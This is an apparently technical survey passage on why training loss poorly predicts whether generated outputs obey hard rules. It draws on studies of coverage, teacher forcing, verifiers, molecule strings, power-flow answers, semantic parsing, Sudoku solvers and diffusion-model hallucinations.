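The model with the lowest loss is the least accurate. The last model has the highest loss because it assigns its answer a probability near 1 even in the 10% of cases where the answer is wrong. The first model is as accurate as the last under greedy decoding but much less accurate under sampling. The decoding method can therefore change how the models rank by accuracy without changing their losses.

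Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

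### Coverage and repeated sampling

If a verifier is available, one can draw many outputs and keep a valid one. This is called best-of-$N$ sampling, and it succeeds if good outputs are not too rare. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $p$ is again the distribution of the data and $q$ that of the model. It is the share of the data to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the true probability, so lower values are better. The excess loss is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. A few outputs with an enormous ratio can raise that average a great deal, but they add no more to the coverage profile than their share of the data.

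This is why the excess loss grew with length in the graph task mentioned earlier, where a model has to find a path through 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes. For 94% of the graphs, there is only one valid path. For another 5%, half of the layers offer two usable nodes, and the data follow a rule for choosing between them that the model cannot learn from the given examples. If the model guesses, each of these layers adds 0.69 nats to its loss, so its excess loss on such graphs grows from 2.8 nats with 8 layers to 8.3 nats with 24. In the coverage profile, these graphs count as at most 5% of the data, whatever their length. Every guess also leads to a valid path, so this part of the excess loss involves no violations.

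In a second graph task, the excess loss fell throughout training, while coverage first improved and then got worse. Each graph has four valid paths, and the data contain one of them. In 90% of the graphs the data's path follows one rule, and in the rest it follows the opposite rule. The model could not tell the two kinds of graph apart. It could only decide how much probability to give to each rule's path, as in these two simplified models:

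| Probability given to the two paths | Excess loss (nats) | $\mathrm{Cov}_5$ | Finds the data's path in 1 draw | In 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 94.1% |

The second model has the lower loss and does better when one draws a single path, but the first does better with five draws. Chen and colleagues likewise found that loss and coverage predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$. Success here means finding the data's own path. Both models in the table always write a valid path, so a verifier that checks only validity would rate them equally.

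Like the excess loss, the coverage profile depends on the unknown true probabilities, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. Each candidate is compared with every rival by the share of validation examples to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The candidate's score is its highest share against any rival, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. With $N = 5$, the first model in the table scores 0% and the second 10%, so the first wins. Chen and colleagues prove that the winner's coverage is close to that of the best candidate, though at a larger $N$. In their experiment, the tournament picked a checkpoint that did better with many draws than the one with the lowest loss.

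The tournament uses only the probabilities of validation examples, so it never evaluates an invalid output. The earlier mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise gives every real example at least 1% of its true probability, so it has perfect coverage for any $N$ above 100. Coverage is a fair measure of the mixture if a verifier will filter several hundred samples, but it is useless if the first sample has to be valid.

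### After the first error

Under teacher forcing, the loss on error-free data doesn't measure how a model continues after its own errors, so two models with the same loss can behave very differently once they make a mistake.

Teacher forcing trains the model to continue text from the data, but during generation the model continues its own text. This difference matters less if the model can't take a token back and the data include all valid outputs. The output then becomes invalid at the first token that rules out every valid completion, and the text before that token is the beginning of a valid output. Training covers such beginnings, so the loss accounts for the step at which the output becomes invalid. The difference matters more if the model can still correct an error, for example while it reasons in writing before it answers. It also matters more if the data contain only some of the valid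 outputs, because the model may then write a valid beginning that it has never seen.

One can measure the effect if a reference model can supply the right probabilities for any beginning. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure that goes back to Arora and colleagues (2022):

$$\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%.$$

Here $R(l)$ is the total divergence from the reference model over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ is the average divergence per token when it continues the reference model's text. If the divergence per token is 0.01 on the reference text, 100 tokens would give a total of 1, so a total of 1.5 on the model's own text is an excess of 50%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison on 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, and the gap widened with length.

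The size of the effect varies by domain. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that it is minor for text, but reports a considerable drop in quality for audio tokens when the model continued from its own output. The drop was larger for models that predict several tokens at once. Long text tasks can suffer too. In the experiments of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accuracy improved when the model's context included only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its earlier mistakes. Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models from the same family could keep a written counter that rises by one each time, although they had lost track of a running sum in the earlier experiments.

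### Generating valid outputs and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues connect the rate of invalid outputs to an easier task, deciding whether a given output is valid. Half of their test cases are real data, all of them valid, and half are drawn uniformly from the set $E$ of invalid outputs. The generative model itself acts as the classifier, labelling an output valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They prove that

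$$1 - Z \;\ge\; 2\,m - \frac{|C|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $1-Z$ is the share of invalid samples and $m$ is the share of test cases that the model mislabels. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the data give to everything labelled valid.

To prove the bound, note that the model labels an invalid output valid only if it gives that output a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of invalid outputs it mislabels is therefore at most the total probability it gives to those mislabelled outputs. The real data it mislabels are among the outputs it labels invalid, and the data give these outputs at most $\delta$ more probability than the model does. At most $|C|/|E|$ of the model's probability there is on valid outputs, and the rest is on invalid ones. Since each kind of test case makes up half of the test, the two mislabelled shares add up to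 twice the overall error rate, which gives the bound.

Likelihood training tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss when one scales all probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a flexible enough model will learn it. When $\delta$ is small, a model that cannot distinguish valid outputs from invalid ones must generate errors. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", using "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model makes the same predictions for each, and even the best trigram model has an error rate of at least one half.

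The bound works in only one direction, so a model that reliably gives valid boards more probability than random grids may still generate mostly invalid ones. The Sudoku mixture of 1% valid boards and 99% random grids gives every valid board far more than the threshold probability and every invalid board slightly less. It therefore classifies every test case correctly, although about 99% of its samples are invalid. Here $\delta$ is 0.99, so the bound places no limit on the error rate. Comparing the probabilities of valid boards and random grids therefore cannot replace sampling from the model.

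### When to choose by loss

The loss is a usable guide for a model that writes one token at a time, if the validation inputs resemble those in actual use and each has a single valid output. But one should convert it to a probability before averaging. If $L_i$ is the total loss on the $i$-th of $n$ validation examples, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-L_i}$$

estimates the validity rate of samples drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. If some inputs have several valid outputs, it estimates a lower bound.

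Averaging the losses first can rank the models incorrectly. With one solution per puzzle, the earlier model, which always solves nine of ten puzzles but almost never solves the tenth, has an average loss of 0.69 nats and a validity rate of 90%. A model with a loss of 0.22 nats on every puzzle has a lower average loss but a validity rate of only 80%.

In other cases, one should generate outputs and count the violations. These cases are models that fill in several tokens at once, puzzles with many solutions, and inputs that are longer or harder than the validation data. The test should use the same decoding method and number of steps as the final application. If 300 independent samples contain no violation, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If two models each produce valid outputs about half the time, 1,000 samples from each can reveal a difference of about five percentage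 points.

If a verifier will filter many samples, the share of inputs with at least one valid output among $N$ draws is more informative than the validity rate of a single draw. When there are too many checkpoints to sample from, the tournament can narrow them down first with less compute, since it needs only their log-probabilities on the validation data.

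## Measuring violations in text and structured data

To count violations, one needs generated outputs, a parser and a verifier. For text and structured data, the measurement has five steps:

1. Generate at least one output for each test input, without constrained decoding, which would hide the violations.
2. Parse each output, which means converting the text into the board, plan or data record it should describe, and note the share that parses.
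3. Check each rule separately and note how often it holds.
4. Calculate the validity rate over all generated outputs, including those that did not parse.
5. For each invalid output, note the position of the first token that the verifier rejects.

Leaving out outputs that do not parse can inflate the validity rate. If 600 of 1,000 outputs parse and 540 of those are valid, the validity rate is 54%, but dividing by the parsed outputs gives 90%. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write plans, which are sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. They avoided this inflation by counting any plan that ran over the length limit as a failure. The model's plans were valid for 82.9% of new problems from the ten domains in its training data, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains,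 so a validity rate applies only to inputs like those in the test.

A report should also give the sampler's settings, because they can change the violation rate. In *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of one network's Sudoku boards that were valid rose from zero with one step to 65.2% with 5 steps and 92.2% with 20.

A verifier can report violations that the model didn't cause, so it should also be run on the reference outputs. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026) does this because the software that infers chemical bonds from atom positions makes mistakes. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal et al. (2026) traced about 64% of compile failures in a benchmark of C code to causes other than the model. Most of these programs lacked the project files they needed, and in others the data set had stripped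 out a function's return type.

Per-element accuracy is especially misleading for mazes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, disabled one of a trained maze solver's internal states. The share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the share of correct cells fell by only 0.8 points, because most cells are walls or open floor that the solver copies from the input.

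### Separate rates for each rule

Work on molecules shows what one can learn from checking rules separately. SMILES notation represents a molecule as a line of text, such as CC(=O)O for acetic acid. A string is valid if its brackets match, the digits that mark the ends of each ring come in pairs, and no atom has an impossible number of bonds. In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained small language models on about 250,000 molecules and drew 1,000 samples from each model. The models in this table have about 206,000 parameters and apply the same block of the network one or more times before generating each token.

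| Passes through the block | Valid | Bracket errors | Ring errors | Bond errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The models need the least computation to learn to match brackets, and bond errors are the most common type that remains. Jindal and Ju assign each invalid molecule only one type of error, so a string with a bracket error may also have a bond error that the table does not show. The table may therefore understate the rates of ring and bond errors, especially in the first row.

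Extra computation raised validity more than extra parameters did. A model with 53,000 parameters and eight passes generated valid molecules 95.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary model ten times as large. Both rates come from a sampler that favours likely tokens and picks only from the top 40, so sampling from the models' unmodified probabilities could give different rates.

### Power grids: simple limits and coupled equations

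An average over all rules can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking the grid's physical limits.

The model reads a description of the grid in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It has to answer in JSON with the active and reactive power of each generator and the voltage magnitude and phase angle at each bus. The test grids have 14, 30 and 118 buses, and a conventional solver supplied the reference solutions. Bernier and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 8 or 32 billion parameters to imitate these solutions, and tested every model on 1,000 queries per experiment.

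The verifier checks that each generator's active power and each bus's voltage magnitude lie within their permitted ranges. It also checks that power balances at each bus $i$:

$$\sqrt{\Delta P_i^2 + \Delta Q_i^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta P_i$ is the difference between the net active power supplied at bus $i$ (generation minus consumption) and the active power that must flow out through the lines given the predicted voltages. $\Delta Q_i$ is the same difference for reactive power, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The constraint score is the percentage of all these individual checks that the answers pass.

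With a few solved examples in the prompt, fine-tuning made more answers well-formed and brought their numbers closer to the reference solutions, as measured by squared error. But the constraint score stayed at about 55–60%.

| Model | Buses | Generator limits met after fine-tuning | Voltage limits met after fine-tuning | Buses in balance before | Buses in balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
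| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 100% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14 | 100% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 100% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The 14-bus grid has five generators, so each answer gets 5 generator checks, 14 voltage checks and 14 balance checks. An answer that meets every generator and voltage limit but balances no bus passes 19 of 33 checks, for a score of 57.6%. On the 30-bus grid, which has six generators, such an answer scores 54.5%. A program that always picked the middle of each permitted range would do at least as well. The plateau at 55–60% therefore reflects the mix of checks more than the models' ability.

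Bernier and colleagues do not report how many answers satisfy every constraint, but the table gives an upper bound. Every bus in a valid answer is balanced, so the share of valid answers cannot exceed the average share of balanced buses. For any fine-tuned model in the table, at most 4.2% of the well-formed answers can be valid, and the true figure may be zero.

A model can meet a limit by getting one number roughly right. Power balance at a bus is harder to satisfy because it depends on the voltages at that bus and every neighbouring bus, and small voltage errors can upset it. On a line with a typical reactance of 0.05 per unit, an error of 0.001 radians in a voltage angle changes the power flow by about 2 megawatts on the usual 100-megawatt base, but adds only one millionth to the summed squared error. On the 14-bus grid, the fine-tuned models had total squared errors of 0.002 to 0.004,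 which allow typical errors of several hundredths.

Some of the imbalance may come from rounding, because the example answers in the prompt give voltages to only three decimals. Running the verifier on reference solutions rounded the same way would show how much.

Some results were above the plateau. Without solved examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 63.8% on the 14-bus grid, so at least 15% of buses were in balance. With examples, it scored 57.8%, but its squared error was also lower, at 0.0039 instead of 0.0053, so the answers closer to the reference satisfied fewer constraints.

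All of these scores leave out malformed answers. Without examples, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored 59.5% on the 14-bus grid, but only 32.8% of its answers could be scored. Counting the rest as failing every check lowers the score to 19.5%. On the 118-bus grid, the fine-tuned Llama model produced no well-formed answers, so it has no constraint score.

Bernier and colleagues also used GRPO to train two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each sample against the average of a group drawn for the same input. The reward was 0.5 for a well-formed answer plus the fraction of checks passed. On the 14-bus grid, an answer that met every limit but balanced no bus could therefore earn 1.08 out of a possible 1.5. The table shows the share of buses in balance.

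| Model | Buses | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 14 | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 30 | 10.6% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 14 | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 30 | 11.7% | 12.5% |

Only the Llama model on the 30-bus grid improved substantially. It still had 17.8% of buses in balance when one power line was disconnected, a situation outside its training data. On the 14-bus grid, both models got worse.

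### Errors late in the output

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal description of its meaning. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, studied a format that lists concepts and links them by numbered references. For example, "Patient +2" after a verb means the person or thing affected is the concept introduced two places later. The output is invalid if it ends before that concept appears. The links must also form a connected graph without cycles.

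Zhang's verifier reads the output token by token and tracks which references are still open. It accepted all 2,264 reference graphs in the development and test sets. Zhang fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter language model on three amounts of data, kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the development set each time, and tested it on 1,132 sentences.

| Training graphs | Invalid when sampled | Invalid under greedy decoding | Median position of the first error under greedy decoding |
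|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 23.9% | 71% of the output |
| 1,256 | 33% | 13.4% | 80% of the output |
| 9,057 | 12% | 4.4% | 89% of the output |

Models trained on more data made fewer errors, and the errors appeared later in the output. In the best model's typical invalid output, the verifier accepted the first 89%. But a mistake can begin before the first rejected token. For example, a model may write "Patient +2" early and never supply the concept, and the verifier rejects the output only when the model tries to end it.

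Checking syntax alone would miss most of these errors. On the development set, the first error in 26% of the best model's invalid outputs was in spelling or syntax. In the rest, it was an unresolved reference, a cycle or another fault that a context-free grammar, which usually defines a programming language's syntax, cannot detect. With 600 training graphs, these other faults were 57% of first errors.

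Zhang also measured how much probability the model gives to tokens that the verifier rejects when the preceding text comes from a reference output. With 600 training graphs, ordinary cross-entropy training reduced this probability from about 14% to below 2% in the first sixth of the run, and to between 0.05% and 0.09% by the end. At that rate, an average output of about 44 tokens would contain a rejected token only 2–4% of the time, yet 55% of samples were invalid. The measurement includes only the 32 most likely tokens at each position and doesn't cover text the model generated itself. A low rate of rejected tokens under teacher forcing therefore does not guarantee valid outputs.

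Masking, a form of constrained decoding, increased the number of valid outputs from 1,082 to 1,130 out of 1,132 for the model with the most training data. Its average score for agreement with the reference graph rose from 88.9 to 91.9 out of 100, with invalid outputs scoring zero. For the model trained on 600 graphs, the average score rose from 61.2 to 75.2.

Masking does not alter outputs that are already valid, so nearly all of the gain comes from outputs that had been invalid. With masking, those outputs scored about 68 on average for the best model, compared with 93 for outputs that were valid without it. With 600 training graphs, the averages were about 59 and 80. Masking repaired the structure, but the repaired outputs described their sentences less accurately than the already valid outputs did, perhaps partly because the sentences behind the repaired outputs were harder.

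The invalid outputs were concentrated on certain sentences. With 600 training graphs, 10.2% of sentences had no valid output among eight samples, 13 times as many as if the samples had failed independently. Long sentences were affected most. When each input has several samples, one should therefore calculate uncertainty over inputs, not individual samples. Zhang found a correlation of about 0.27 between the validity of two samples for the same sentence. With this correlation, eight samples for one sentence give about as much information about the overall validity rate as three samples for different sentences.

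### Supervised models that solve Sudoku

Supervised training can also produce models that almost never break a rule. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained an ordinary language model with 42 million parameters that solved 98.9% of 100,000 random Sudoku puzzles. Its training examples record the searches of a solver that fills in every cell the basic rules determine, then guesses a digit and continues. If the solver reaches a contradiction, it writes a special token, returns to the last guess and tries another digit.

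Often several next moves are correct. If $S$ is the set of correct moves and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to move $i$, the loss at that step is

$$-\sum_{i \in S} \log p_i.$$

This loss is lowest when the model divides all its probability equally among the correct moves. It is still a form of cross-entropy under teacher forcing, so the model learned to satisfy the constraints without a penalty or a reward. An earlier model by Shah and colleagues had the same architecture, but its training examples contained only logical deductions, with no guesses. It solved 67.2% of puzzles from a similar collection.

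In a second version, the model makes only one guess and starts again if the basic rules cannot then complete the board. This version solved 99.8% of puzzles. Here $S$ contains the guesses that lead to a solution, and the loss for the guess is

$$-\log \sum_{i \in S} p_i.$$

This loss has the same form as $-\log Z$, the loss due to invalid outputs, because only the total probability of a successful guess matters. The expected number of guesses is one divided by that total. The median puzzle took 1.5 guesses with this loss, compared with 2.2 with the loss summed over separate moves.

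In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) also found that training on recorded failures helped. A language model fine-tuned only on correct solutions to 4×4 Sudoku solved 65% of puzzles of mixed difficulty and 48% of the hardest type. They then had the model attempt puzzles, used a verifier to find its mistakes, and trained it to return to the right earlier step. This raised the rates to 82% and 66%.

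Other models solve Sudoku without writing out steps. A recursive model applies the same small network many times to an internal state, then predicts all 81 cells at once. Predicting each cell separately need not produce conflicting digits if the puzzle has only one solution. Each puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, has only one solution, so exact match and validity are the same measure.

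Rodrigues and Kang compared architectures with similar numbers of parameters on this collection, using the same puzzles and training procedure. An ordinary transformer that processes the puzzle once got about 61% of cells right but solved at most 0.4% of boards. A recurrent transformer with 16 rounds of processing got 81.4% of cells right and solved 51.4% of boards. The boards it failed to solve had 31 wrong cells on average, so most were not near misses. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 0% for models that predict the solution in a single pass.

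More recent recursive models do much better. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a 5-million-parameter network on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 altered copies of each. At the end of training, it solved 91.2% of 422,786 test puzzles. The network runs for 16 rounds, and after each round the training loss sums the cross-entropy over all cells. A smaller loss term trains the network to predict whether its current board is completely correct, which helps decide when to stop during training. Running the trained network for 64 rounds increased the share of solved puzzles to 96.7%.

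Glass and colleagues list even higher results from other researchers. One model reached 98.75% by following several random paths in parallel and choosing among them. Drozdova and colleagues reached 99.90% by repeatedly applying a network trained to remove noise from boards.

These models can still overfit. Glass and colleagues retrained an earlier design, the Tiny Recursive Model, for comparison. It solved 88.3% of test puzzles at its best checkpoint but only 77.3% at the end of training, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. Their own network without its averaging mechanism solved 99.3% of training puzzles but 55.0% of test puzzles.

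A maze in the Maze-Hard benchmark can have several shortest paths, and the choice of which one to use as the reference affects training. Glass and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model's exact match fell from 84.6% to 11.7% when its training data included rotated and mirrored mazes with their paths transformed in the same way. Each transformed path was still a shortest path, but not always the one the original search program would have picked. When they instead reran that program on each transformed maze, exact match reached 94.5%. The 11.7% score does not show how many of the model's other paths were valid, because checking that would require a verifier.

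## Tracing violations in models trained on pixel losses

Suppose a diffusion model generates a Sudoku board as a picture, with a handwritten digit of 28×28 pixels in each of the 81 cells. The picture has 63,504 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. As an illustration, assume that replacing one digit with a wrong one changes 150 pixels from one extreme to the other. This makes the board invalid, but the mean squared error is only

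$$\frac{150}{63{,}504} \approx 0.0024.$$

Brightening every pixel by 0.05 breaks no rule and gives a mean squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. Writing the right digit in different handwriting may also change 150 pixels. A valid board with this change in every cell would have 81 times the loss of the board with the wrong digit.

The training loss, however, compares the real board with the network's prediction from a noisy copy, not with a finished sample. When there is little noise, the digits are legible, and the network can clean them up without using the rules of Sudoku. Using the rules lowers the loss only where a digit is hard to read and the other cells help determine it. Even there, much of the loss may come from the handwriting, which the rules don't determine.

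An invalid sample can therefore have two causes. The denoiser, the network that predicts the clean image, may not have learned the rule. Or the sampler, the procedure that turns many such predictions into a finished image, may fail to use what the denoiser has learned.

### Why the best prediction is an average

Let $y$ be a clean image and $z = \alpha y + \beta\epsilon$ a noisy copy of it. Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strengths of image and noise, with $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. The network receives $z$ and predicts a clean image $f(z)$. Several clean images may be compatible with the same $z$. If $m$ is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given $z$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

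$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(z) - y\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = \lVert f(z) - m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y - m\rVert^2 \mid z\right].$$

The mixed term is zero because the differences $y - m$ average to zero. The last term does not depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when $f(z) = m$. The last term remains even for a perfect model, as the entropy of the data does in a token loss.

An average of valid outputs can be invalid. This maze has a wall in the middle, the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. A 1 marks a cell on the path.

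```
Path A       Path B       Average
1  1  1      1  0  0      1    0.5  0.5
0  #  1      1  #  0      0.5   #   0.5
0  0  1      1  1  1      0.5  0.5  1
```

If the noise hides which of the two equally common paths an image shows, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. Marking only the cells above 0.5 as path would leave the start and the goal unconnected, and also marking the cells at 0.5 would produce a closed loop. The average has a squared error of only 1.5, because six cells are each off by 0.5. Predicting either path alone gives an error of 0 half the time and 6 the other half, or 3 on average.

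### How repeated denoising can still reach a valid image

The best prediction changes as the noise falls. For a given $z$, the weight of each clean image $y$ in the average is proportional to

$$p(y)\, e^{-\lVert z - \alpha y\rVert^2 / 2\beta^2}.$$

For a noisy copy of path A whose noise favours neither path, the odds of A against B are $e^{3\alpha^2/\beta^2}$ to 1. Path A has 58% of the weight when $\alpha^2$ is 0.1, 95% when it is 0.5, and practically all of it when it is 0.9.

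A sampler starts from pure noise, which by chance slightly favours one path. The prediction leans towards that path, the sampler takes a small step that way, and the next prediction leans further. Therefore, with exact predictions and small enough steps, every sample ends on path A or path B.

At low noise, the exact prediction switches from one path to the other over a tiny range of $z$. A trained network tends to replace this jump with a gradual slope. If the sampler reaches a state on the slope, the network predicts something between the two valid outputs.

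### Samples between valid outputs

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a diffusion model trained on single numbers. The training data were 50,000 draws from three normal distributions, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million samples from the trained model fell between the centres, where the true distribution has practically no probability. Such samples became rarer with more training data, wider gaps between the centres and more sampling steps.

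To find the cause, they compared the network with the true score, the direction in which the probability of noisy data rises fastest. Score and average prediction carry the same information, because Tweedie's formula converts one into the other:

$$m = \frac{z + \beta^2 \nabla \log q(z)}{\alpha},$$

where $q$ is the distribution of noisy data and the gradient of its logarithm is the score. The true score jumped between the centres, while the learned score was smoother. When Aithal and colleagues ran the sampler with the true score, no samples fell between the centres. In this experiment, then, the error came from the network's approximation.

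Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 64×64 images with three columns. The first column can contain only a triangle, the second only a square and the third only a pentagon, each half the time, so no training image repeats a shape. About 5% of generated images repeated one. The researchers locate the blending in the network's internal representation, since these images are not pixel averages of training images.

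The network's predictions of the clean image fluctuated more while it was generating an invalid image. Filtering by this variance removed 95% of the invalid images and kept 95% of the valid ones. If 5% of images are invalid before filtering, about 0.3% of the remaining images are invalid. On photographs of hands, where the violations were extra or missing fingers, the same filter removed 80% of the invalid images and kept 81% of the valid ones.

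Later work supports the explanation but also shows that the fault is hard to repair. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) deliberately smoothed the learned score by penalising large weights more strongly or by using less training data. Both changes produced more samples outside the true distribution.

*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) sharpened the score during sampling. For single numbers, this reduced the samples between the centres from 250 to 28 in 100,000. For images of shapes, it reduced images with a repeated shape from 6.0% to 2.1% but increased blank, noisy images from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the share of good images stayed at 92%.

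*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that a blend of training examples is not necessarily an error. It cites a model that users can steer towards useful combinations of attributes that are missing from the training data. Determining whether a blend breaks a hard constraint requires a verifier.

### Rough rules and exact ratios

Some rules are much easier to learn from pixels than others. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on four kinds of 32×32 images, each with a coarse rule and an exact one. In the first kind, the coarse rule is that a pole stands between the sun and the pole's shadow, and the exact rule is that the shadow has the length implied by the sun's height. The other three kinds show two rectangles that shrink with distance, two touching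 circles, and two squares.

The training sets contained 2,000 to 4,000 images. Han and colleagues generated 2,000 images of each kind and measured them with a program that finds the objects by colour. In the table, $R^2$ measures how closely the generated images follow the exact rule, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Images | Exact rule | Missing an object | Coarse rule broken | $R^2$ for the exact rule |
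|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and shadow | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 30.2% | 1 image | 0.85 |
| Rectangles | Height proportional to distance | 40.5% | none | 0.83 |
| Circles | Radii in the ratio √2 | 41.8% | none | 0.57 |
| Squares | Sides in the ratio 1.5 | 24.9% | none | 0.79 |

The coarse rules appear to have been learned almost perfectly, but these counts exclude images in which the program did not find every object. Those images, between a quarter and two fifths of the total, failed a more basic requirement.

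Only ten of the sun images came within 1% of the exact rule. Limited measurement precision may partly explain this, since moving the end of a 16-pixel shadow by one pixel changes its length by 6%. The $R^2$ values are more reliable evidence, because the same program gave values near 1 on the training images. The pattern was the same with larger training sets of up to 40,000 images, a higher resolution and other architectures.

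Han and colleagues also conclude from a theorem that the training objective is incompatible with learning such rules. In their simplified images, two patches have sizes $\zeta$ and $1-\zeta$, which always add up to 1. The theorem concerns a two-layer network that processes each patch separately. If the patches have many more pixels than the network has neurons, then wherever gradient descent converges, the sizes implied by the network's predictions violate the rule by an error that does not vanish. For the simplest such network, with one linear neuron per patch, both the average error and the random variation around it are positive constants.

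This result comes more from the network than from the loss. A network that never processes the two patches together cannot adjust one to the other, just as a network that fills in Sudoku cells separately cannot coordinate them. Another theorem in the same paper shows that the true score obeys the rule at every noise level, because an average of pairs that sum to 1 also sums to 1. Since the true score minimises the training loss, a network able to represent it could not lower its loss by breaking the rule.

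Guidance helped a little. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images that obey the exact rule and used it to steer the sampler, which raised $R^2$ from 0.57 to 0.67 for the circles and from 0.85 to 0.90 for the sun images. The classifier was right only 60–80% of the time, so it could not steer the sampler precisely.

### The order of generation

In *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models*, Wewer, Pogodzinski and colleagues (2025) built a Sudoku test from one million valid boards, drawn with handwritten digits. A separate classifier reads the generated digits, and a program checks the rules. An ordinary diffusion model solved 99.4% of easy puzzles but only 0.8% of hard ones, which have at most 26 clues. Its individual digits looked realistic, and Wewer and colleagues suggested that the model had produced superficial solutions that "satisfy the pixel-wise MSE loss well enough".

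Their own results are evidence against blaming the loss alone. They trained a second model, a Spatial Reasoning Model, with a similar squared error but a separate noise level for each cell. This model can denoise all cells together or finish one cell before starting the next. The network also estimates its uncertainty, so the sampler can start with the cell that has the lowest estimated uncertainty. The last four rows of the table all use the same trained network.

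| Model and order | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 99.4% | 53.6% | 0.8% |
| Spatial Reasoning Model, all cells together | 99.8% | 59.0% | 1.0% |
| One cell at a time, random order | 99.8% | 56.8% | 2.4% |
| One cell at a time, order based on shared rows, columns and boxes | 99.6% | 66.2% | 26.6% |
| One cell at a time, most certain first | 99.8% | 75.4% | 51.6% |

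The sampler starts with the most certain cells, so it first commits to digits that the clues already determine and can then use them to fill in later cells. For comparison, a program that knows the rules and fills in the most constrained cells first, but never revises a choice, solved 67.2% of the hard puzzles.

The best order for denoising patches depends on the task. In another test, each image must contain equal numbers of pixels in two colours. The same kind of model succeeded 5.4% of the time when it denoised all patches together and 51.8% when it started them one after another but let their denoising overlap. An ordinary diffusion model succeeded 25.0% of the time.

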